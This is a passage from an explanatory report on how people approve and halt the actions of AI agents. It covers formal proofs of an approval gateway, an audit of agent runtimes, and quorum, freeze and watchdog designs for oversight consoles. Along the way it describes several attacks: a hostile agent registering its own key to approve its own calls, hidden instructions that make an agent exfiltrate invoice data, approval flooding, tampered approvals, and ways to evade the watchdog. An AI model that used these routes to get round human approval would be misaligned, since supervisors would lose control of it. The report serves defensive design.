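Simulations can only try particular attacks, so Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the gateway in Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of messages, over any number of sessions, can break a stated property. The attacker in the model chooses every tool call and sees everything the gateway sends back.

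Tamarin returned the expected result for all 53 statements, or lemmas. Many of the lemmas concern deliberately weakened versions of the gateway, for which the expected result was that an attack exists, so 53 is not the number of guarantees proven for the gateway.

The main guarantee is that an action runs only if the user has approved that exact action. It depends on three assumptions:

- **The user reads the card.** They decide from its trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
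- **Registration is closed.** Only the owner of the device can register a user's first key.
- **The page is honest.** It shows the action that matches the challenge it gives to the passkey.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without closed registration, for example, the agent can register its own key and approve its own calls. If the page misrepresents the action, the user sees one action and signs another, as happened at Bybit.

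Some guarantees need fewer assumptions. An approval works at most once even if all three assumptions fail. If the page misrepresents the action, a valid signature still proves that the user's passkey signed that digest, but not that the user agreed to the action. Replacing the passkey with a shared secret key broke only one of the main properties, an outsider's ability to verify the approval. This supports the earlier argument about what a signature adds over an HMAC.

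The model leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing permission lets the agent change. It also can't show whether people read the card.

### What agent software does by default

The ten packages in the audit, called runtimes, handle the pause while an agent waits for approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran tests on nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the runtimes have two ways of asking a person, so the results have twelve rows. In eight of these, the researchers could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed:

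| Runtime | Can somebody change the action after approval? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No. It rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. |
| AutoGen (approval of code) | No. It runs exactly the approved code. |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) SDK | No. The arguments stay on the server. |
| Google ADK | Only somebody who can write to its stored sessions. |
| LangGraph | Yes, anyone with access to the paused run. |
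| Agno | Yes, anyone with access to the paused run. |
| Pydantic AI | Yes, whoever supplies the message history. |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | Yes, a later piece of the developer's code can. The researchers rate this as minor. |

Kumar had reported this weakness in Agno up to version 3.0.9. The audit found it again in 3.1.3, the latest version the researchers tested.

An approval can pass this test and still be unsafe. MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an approval form that shows whatever text the tool's server supplies. In a test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both payments went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification advises developers not to use this form for sensitive requests.

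In five rows, an approval worked a second time after somebody restored an earlier state of the run. Restoring a backup can have the same effect. None of the seven rows where the researchers could measure flooding had a limit on it. In five runtimes, a single model turn created 20 waiting requests.

None of the runtimes produced an approval record that a third party could verify, because they store an approval as an unsigned flag. This finding comes from reading how the software works, since no experiment could show it. Developers can add signatures and limits, but a company building a console on one of these runtimes shouldn't assume that the built-in pause provides them.

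### What AP2 and Microsoft's design commit to

The researchers also attacked two designs that are meant to tie approvals to actions. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is for agents that shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed messages, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Both contain a digest of the merchant-signed shopping cart, so a payment approved for one cart can't pay for another.

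According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the Payment Mandate must also include the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge. The user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not use a language model for any of its work. If the user won't be present, they sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of shops. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, which the user's mandate specifies.

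However, AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the user has approved, so the user doesn't always sign. The merchant then relies on the company's word that the user agreed, much as it would with a service that holds its users' keys.

AP2 rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to change what a mandate covered. However, they found that the sample approval screen shows a name the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same. They also found that a spending limit for repeated purchases works only if the developer keeps a running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the limit both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

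In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens before anybody signs. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high in at least one of five set-ups. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. An attacker who alters the catalogue data or tool results that the agent reads can make it prepare an unwanted purchase with a valid mandate, without forging anything. Similarly, a supervisor misled by a false log can sign a resume order, and the signature will be valid.

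Microsoft (2026) advertises approval workflows with a quorum for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Under ADR 0030, a design document accepted in June 2026, the toolkit ties an approval to an action by computing a digest of the complete action. It accepts each approval once and refuses if anything is missing. It doesn't count a language model's advice as a person's approval.

Kodathala and colleagues call this the strongest outside design they tested. The toolkit detected added recipients and changes they made to an action after approval. It let them open 50 requests at once because ADR 0030 leaves flood limits to the surrounding software.

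The approver doesn't sign anything under ADR 0030. The digest ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but an auditor has to trust the system's own record that a particular person approved it. For a console, this design would protect against an agent that changes its request, but probably not against an intruder who can write approvals into the toolkit's records.

### What people approved

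Two other studies from 2026 did test people, though without signatures. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

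Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

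The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, as each display had only 20 participants. But people who saw the exact action, which is what a trusted display shows, still approved 43.3 per cent of the unsafe requests. Many of those requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. Even when the problem was visible in the request itself, people with the best display approved 7 of 40.

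In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

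In that group, 148 of 245 unrequested actions ran, including 133 that participants had approved. The group's blocking rate for these actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on every action separately. Nobody had forged a display or stolen a session, so if participants had signed their approvals, all 133 signatures would have been valid.

### How much of this applies to a supervisor's console

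The results on binding should carry over well to oversight consoles. An enforcement point can compare a digest and record a used approval the same way whether the action is a payment or an order to resume an agent. This should be easier on a console, which has few kinds of action, than in a gateway that must handle any tool.

The results on trusted cards apply only partly to a supervisor's decisions. In the simulations, the approver could compare the card with the user's request, and a supervisor can likewise compare a card with the order they have just given. But the supervisor has no written answer to check against on the harder question of whether agent 7 should resume at all. They have to work that out from the log, so the study by Hossain and colleagues is probably a better guide to that decision than the 3 per cent figure from the simulations.

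The gateway tests also involved a different attacker from the one a console may face. In the tests, the agent was hostile, but the gateway, the approval page and the phone were not compromised. On a console, an attacker may control the page or the server, a case the proofs exclude by assumption. The tests are therefore not evidence that supervisors can do without a second device, because none of them put a false display on the first device.

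In the experiments, refusing a request was at worst a nuisance, but on a console, refusing or delaying a freeze can leave a hijacked agent running. If a console copied the gateway's limit of three waiting requests per user, an intruder with stolen sessions could fill all three places and block the supervisor's order. The limits should therefore apply to orders that resume agents or loosen rules, but not to orders that stop agents.

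A hijacked agent could also flood supervisors with decisions by getting itself frozen again and again. It can't send orders to a console that accepts only supervisors' requests, but each freeze requires a supervisor to decide whether to resume it. A single approval from a tired supervisor would set the agent running again, so the console has to limit signers' fatigue as well as prevent forged signatures.

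None of these experiments shows how often trained supervisors would sign a wrong order. To measure that, researchers would have to let supervisors work on a realistic console for weeks, falsify the page or the log a few times, and count how often the supervisors signed anyway. Attacks would have to be rare, because people who know that half the requests are malicious, as in the study's test set, are likely to read more carefully than people who haven't seen an attack in months.

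## Who may stop the system, and what if signers are tired, absent or corrupt?

Requiring a signature for every binding action can also slow down an honest supervisor. If the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster, it can keep paying until the supervisor signs a freeze. If the supervisor has left their hardware key at home, that might take hours.

A console can reduce this conflict by making it easier to stop an agent than to resume it. Stopping an agent by mistake usually wastes some time, but resuming it by mistake can let it send out money that nobody can get back.

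### How many signatures AgentCity requires

In *AgentCity*, software can freeze an agent without asking anybody. It does so when the agent exceeds 40 tool calls or 120 messages to other agents on one task, or when both embedding models find its behaviour too unusual. The freeze takes effect on the machine where the agent runs, before the blockchain has confirmed it. People can order a freeze too, and the number of signatures depends on the action:

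| Action | Signatures needed | Can somebody undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze an agent | None if an automatic rule applies, otherwise one | Yes, but the task starts again |
| Trigger an emergency stop | None after repeated freezes, otherwise one | Yes |
| Terminate a mission | One | No |
| Resume an agent | One | Not what the agent does in the meantime |
| Loosen a safety threshold | One | Not what agents do in the meantime |
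| Clear an emergency stop | At least two | Not what agents do in the meantime |

Only the emergency stop is harder to clear than to trigger. Resuming a single agent takes one signature, the same as freezing it. None of the four checks on a settings change tests whether an emergency stop is in effect. One adjudicator could therefore loosen the guard during a stop, and the agents would restart under the looser guard once two colleagues had cleared the stop.

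Terminating a mission also stops it, but permanently, so it should probably need more signatures than a freeze. A console could group actions by how much harm a wrong order would do before somebody could reverse it, which would put termination with resuming.

Even a freeze can cause problems, because a resumed task starts from the beginning. An invoice agent that had already made a payment might make it again, unless the bank recognises the duplicate. The system saves the agent's instructions, tool calls and unfinished output for the adjudicator to examine. The adjudicator can also correct the task's instructions before resuming it. This resets the count of tool calls, so the agent can continue without the limit being raised for everyone.

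### Pausing and unpausing deployed contracts

Blockchain services that hold customers' money face the same conflict, and some give the two powers to different people. A contract by Layr Labs, whose code is on Etherscan, a site for inspecting the Ethereum blockchain, has separate roles for pausing and unpausing. It has up to 256 pause switches, so developers can stop one function and leave the others running.

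*Pausable/Unpausable admin*, documentation for the lending service Gearbox, allows an account with a single key to pause, because that is quick, but recommends requiring several signers to unpause. *AgentCity* applies the same rule to its emergency stop.

Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a more restricted power at the cryptocurrency staking service. Any three members of a six-person committee could pause customers' withdrawals for 11 days. They could do this only once, and the right expired automatically on 1 March 2026. Other groups, each needing three of five signatures, can disable transfers between blockchains. In most cases, the roles Lido lists let the group switch transfers off but not on again.

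An 11-day limit makes sense when a pause keeps customers from their own money, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that somebody may have hijacked, because the agent would restart without anyone having checked it. A freeze should last until somebody signs a decision about it.

Collecting several signatures can take too long. In April 2026 an attacker took about $292 million in cryptocurrency from Kelp DAO. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), the group with the power to pause froze the main contracts about 46 minutes after the theft. The freeze came too late to prevent the theft, but it blocked two further attempts.

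Automatic rules can be faster. When thieves took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, automatic controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, every newer pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. Many older pools stayed open because their contracts allowed a pause only for a limited time after launch, and Balancer said they were "outside the pause window" (FXStreet, 2025). An expiring right to stop the system limits abuse, but somebody has to renew it for as long as the system runs.

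### Can an intruder use the stop as a weapon?

If one signature can stop everything, then anyone who steals a signing key can do so, as can a supervisor with a grudge. A day's halt could be expensive for a company that depends on its agents, and in some jobs stopping is itself dangerous. An agent that controls cooling equipment, for example, needs a safe state to fall back to.

The objection justifies limiting the stop, but not making it as hard as resuming. An intruder who freezes the invoice agent delays some payments but also draws attention to the stolen key. Colleagues can then suspend that key and restart the agents. If freezing the agent took three signatures, an intruder who resumed it could do far more damage while colleagues looked for the third signer.

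The limits on stopping agents can depend on how many agents a stop affects. One signer could freeze any single agent. One signer could also halt all the company's agents, but a second would have to confirm within an hour. The agents would stay stopped during that hour, and if nobody confirmed, the console would call more people instead of restarting them.

A console could even let logged-in supervisors freeze individual agents without a key, so that someone who left their key at home can still act at once. This breaks the strict rule that a session only opens views, but the exception seems reasonable if each session can freeze only two or three agents and only a signature can resume them.

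Attackers can also cause a stop without any key. Ruan and Zhang point out that three suspicious-looking events spread over 19 minutes would be enough to force an emergency stop in *AgentCity*. One of their remedies is to tolerate more freezes from agents with a good record. For a reputation score ρ between 0 and 1,000, the number of freezes that triggers the stop is:

```
3 + floor(3 × ρ / 1000)
```

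A new agent with a score of 0 triggers the stop after three freezes, one with a score of 900 after five, and one with a perfect score after six. The drawback is that a trusted agent also gets more chances after someone hijacks it.

Another remedy seems to make it easier for attackers to trigger one emergency stop after another, which Ruan and Zhang want it to prevent. After each stop, the period over which the system counts freezes doubles, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. An attacker can cause the three freezes needed for another stop more easily in 40 minutes than in 20.

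### How large should a quorum be?

A larger quorum protects against stolen keys and corrupt signers, but makes it harder to get anything signed. Suppose a company has seven signers, and each has an even chance of answering a call at night within 15 minutes, independently of the others:

| Signatures required | Stolen keys an attacker needs | Lost keys that block the action | Chance that enough signers answer |
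| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 94% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 23% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1% |

One signature is appropriate for freezing an agent. Requiring two to resume it would be enough to stop a thief who has only one key. Requiring five would make sense only for changes that can wait until morning, such as adding a new signer.

In Schrock's receipt format, a partial set of signatures gives no authority, and all of them must arrive before the approval expires, which is after 15 minutes in the draft's example.

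Real signers aren't independent, so the table is too optimistic. They go to the same conferences and use the same brand of key. Lido lists separate three-of-five groups for ten blockchains, but the same five people sign in every group. Anything that keeps three of them away from their keys disables all ten brakes.

*AgentCity* uses "quorum" to mean the number of adjudicators who must be registered before a mission can start, not the number who must sign an action. The default is seven and the minimum is five. Ruan and Zhang prefer seven because removing a corrupt adjudicator takes two-thirds of the votes. With seven adjudicators, that means five votes, so five honest adjudicators can remove two corrupt ones. With five adjudicators, it means four votes, so three honest adjudicators could not remove two corrupt ones.

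They also estimate that bribing five of the seven adjudicators on a mission worth $100,000 would cost at least $71,429, because each adjudicator would deposit $14,286 and could lose it for misconduct.

This estimate assumes that an attacker must bribe five adjudicators, but the specification is inconsistent about how many decide a settings change. Its discussion of limitations describes a five-person team that decides all settings changes by majority vote, while its procedure for changing a setting lists one signature and no vote. If developers built the procedure as written, an attacker could raise the anomaly threshold from 2 to 5 by bribing one adjudicator, for about a fifth of the estimated price.

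A quorum cannot stop signers who conspire. Schrock acknowledges this and claims only that the signatures make a conspiracy traceable, because each signature identifies the person who approved.

### When a key is lost or nobody answers

Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes how a system that needs every key can fail. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could conspire to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, and nobody could count the votes.

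IACR (2025) ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December. According to the journalist Graham Turner, it also replaced the trustee, began requiring only two of the three key parts for decryption, and promised clearer written procedures. These keys decrypted votes instead of signing orders, but a missing key has the same effect on the number available in both cases. A company should expect to lose some keys too, since even an organisation of cryptographers lost one of three.

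Backup signers can cover for people who are ill or on holiday. Under Schrock's rules, a deputy can approve only what the absent person could have approved and chose to delegate. Each delegation needs its own signature, and Schrock recommends a chain of no more than two. As of July 2026, the reference software did not yet check these rules.

*AgentCity* has a riskier fallback. If fewer than four of the seven adjudicators are active and free of conflicts of interest, a senior adjudicator can act alone. The log marks such an action as unilateral, and an audit follows the mission. By then a wrongly resumed agent may have finished its work. An attacker who holds the senior adjudicator's key also has a reason to keep the others offline. It would be safer to let a senior adjudicator acting alone stop agents but not resume them.

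The specification's time-outs are better designed, because silence never counts as approval. If nobody reviews an output within an hour, the request goes to backup adjudicators, and after another hour without a review the task fails.

A blockchain outage is harder to handle. Tasks already running continue, but the system holds back their results. After 30 minutes it triggers an emergency stop, and if no adjudicator has responded two hours after the outage began, it cancels the mission. A signed freeze would presumably have to wait for the blockchain too, and holding back results doesn't undo a payment. A console needs a way to send a signed stop order directly to the machine running the agent.

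### One signature from several devices

In an ordinary quorum, each person makes a separate signature and the enforcement point counts them. With a threshold signature, several devices jointly produce one signature, which the enforcement point checks with a single public key. No device ever holds the complete private key.

Suppose that any two of three devices should be able to sign, and that the private key is a secret number *s*. During set-up, the devices receive three shares that depend on *s* and a random number *a*:

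```
share 1 = s + a
share 2 = s + 2a
share 3 = s + 3a
```

One share reveals nothing about *s*, because *a* could be anything. Two shares determine it. For example, twice share 1 minus share 2 is *s*. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number.)

The devices don't combine their shares, because whichever device did so would know the key. In the Boneh-Lynn-Shacham (BLS) signature scheme, a signature is essentially the private key multiplied by a value derived from the message. Each device multiplies that value by its own share. Twice the first result minus the second equals the signature the whole key would have made.

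Pelissier's *What Are BLS Signatures and How Do They Work?* describes multi-signatures, a related technique that also produces one compact signature. Each participant in a multi-signature has their own complete key.

A threshold signature looks the same whichever two devices took part, so the log can't show who approved the action unless the devices keep a separate record. Individual signatures are therefore better for oversight when several people share a decision.

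Threshold signatures are more useful for protecting one supervisor's key. The supervisor could split it among a phone, a security key and a spare in a safe. A thief would need two of the three, and the supervisor could lose one and still sign. Both devices used to sign should display the action. Otherwise, the second protects against theft but not against a misleading page.

### When a signer approves everything

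Signatures don't make actions safer if a supervisor approves every request without reading it, because an attacker then only needs to get a request into the queue. The signatures are still valid and show who approved each action, which helps an investigation later.

In *AgentCity*, an automatic watchdog raises an alert if an adjudicator approves more than 20 requests in a row, approves more than 95 per cent of requests, or loosens more than three settings within 30 days. Two alerts about the same adjudicator freeze the system. Every adjudicator without an alert must sign to lift the freeze, so one lost key can keep it in place. After 72 hours, agents may finish their current step but can't begin the next one, and no new missions can start.

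Ruan and Zhang estimate the false alarms by assuming that an honest adjudicator approves 85 per cent of requests. The chance of 20 approvals in a row is then:

```
0.85^20 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%
```

This figure is the chance that 20 particular decisions are all approvals, but the paper treats it as the chance of a false alarm per adjudicator in 30 days. A busy adjudicator has many opportunities to begin such a run. If an adjudicator makes 100 independent decisions in a month, the chance of more than 20 approvals in a row somewhere among them is over a third.

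The result also depends heavily on how many requests deserve approval. If honest adjudicators approve 95 per cent of requests, the formula gives 36 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent. The specification's table gives 24.4 per cent for this case, which doesn't match its formula. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the limits need adjusting to real behaviour, and suggest a warning and an investigation before any freeze.

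The guard's mistakes could set off the watchdog. With an estimated 23 mistaken freezes a day, each of seven adjudicators would have three or four to undo. If nearly all the freezes are mistakes, an adjudicator who correctly resumes each agent will pass 20 approvals in a row within a week. The pseudocode also sets no minimum number of decisions for the 95 per cent rule. Read literally, a new adjudicator's first approval raises an alert because the approval rate is then 100 per cent, and the second approval freezes the system.

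The watchdog is also easy to evade. A corrupt adjudicator can refuse one harmless request in every 20, which gives an approval rate of exactly 95 per cent and no run of approvals longer than 19. Adjudicators also earn a fee for each output they review, which encourages honest ones to hurry.

Schrock suggests measures that look more directly at whether people read what they sign:

- **Signing times.** If most signatures arrive almost as fast as the device allows, the signer probably isn't reviewing anything.
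- **Refusal rates.** A signer who never refuses may be getting only good requests, or may be approving out of habit.
- **Drills.** With the signers' consent, the organisation sometimes displays one action and submits another for signing, and counts how many people notice.

Of these, only a drill tests a signer on a request with a known right answer. The enforcement point should keep a list of the drill requests and reject them, so that a mistaken signature does no harm. Signing times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 16 seconds even with the shortest description, so a signature after three seconds is suspicious. But a signature after three minutes doesn't show that the supervisor read the request carefully, because they may have been away from the screen.

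### What studies found about approval habits

Recent studies of people who use AI agents suggest that habitual approval is common. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, sometimes because of a deadline. Both results are self-reported.

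*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. Approving each action instead could mean answering hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

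Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on all 18 actions approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Those who had first written standing rules saw only 10.9 prompts on average, yet approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the second group saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of months of approvals.

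Careful review is also tiring. Hossain and colleagues asked participants to rate their workload on a standard scale. The average was 27 with the short description and 43 or 44 with the two displays that gave the full evidence. A supervisor can probably review the full evidence a few times a day, but not for every tool call.

None of these people were trained supervisors with hardware keys. Having to pick up a device and enter a PIN might make a signer pause, or the signer might start doing it out of habit.

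### Signing a mandate for routine work

To keep signatures few, a supervisor can sign a standing mandate for routine work and then sign separately only for actions with high stakes. The authenticator that Ganesan proposes works this way for agents that use outside services. Once a person has read the mandate in plain language and signed it, each request takes these steps:

1. The agent asks to do something, such as publish a software package. The program that runs the agent supplies the address of the service, so the agent can't lie about it.
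2. The authenticator, a separate program with its own keys in secure hardware, checks that the mandate allows this action and hasn't expired.
3. If the action is routine, the authenticator signs it with the agent's key. Nobody has to do anything.
4. If the mandate lists the action as needing fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone. Their passkey signs a digest of that one action.
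5. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any fresh approval, and then issues a short-lived token.

An agent can pass part of its mandate to another agent if the mandate allows this, but can't add to that mandate. An administrator can cancel the agent's credential at any time.

The same idea could reduce the number of signatures on an oversight console. In the morning, the supervisor of the invoice agent might sign a mandate with these terms:

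| Term | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Agent 7, on the invoice task only |
| Allowed without a new signature | Resume after a freeze for too many tool calls, at most twice and up to 60 calls in total |
| Needs a new signature | Resuming after any other kind of freeze, or if the agent has tried to change bank details |
| Expires | 18:00 today |

The enforcement point would then automatically resume the agent after its 41st call, and the supervisor would sign only for unusual cases. An attacker can also learn from the mandate exactly how much is possible without a signature, so the mandate needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. A freeze by any supervisor should cancel the mandate.

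A broad mandate can be worse than many small approvals, because one careless signature covers a whole day. People may also write mandates that save them little work, like the many "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. On a console, someone who knows the agents well could prepare a few standard mandates, and a second person could check them before anyone signs.

Ganesan has no performance measurements for the unfinished authenticator and leaves future user studies to test whether people read the requests for fresh approval carefully.
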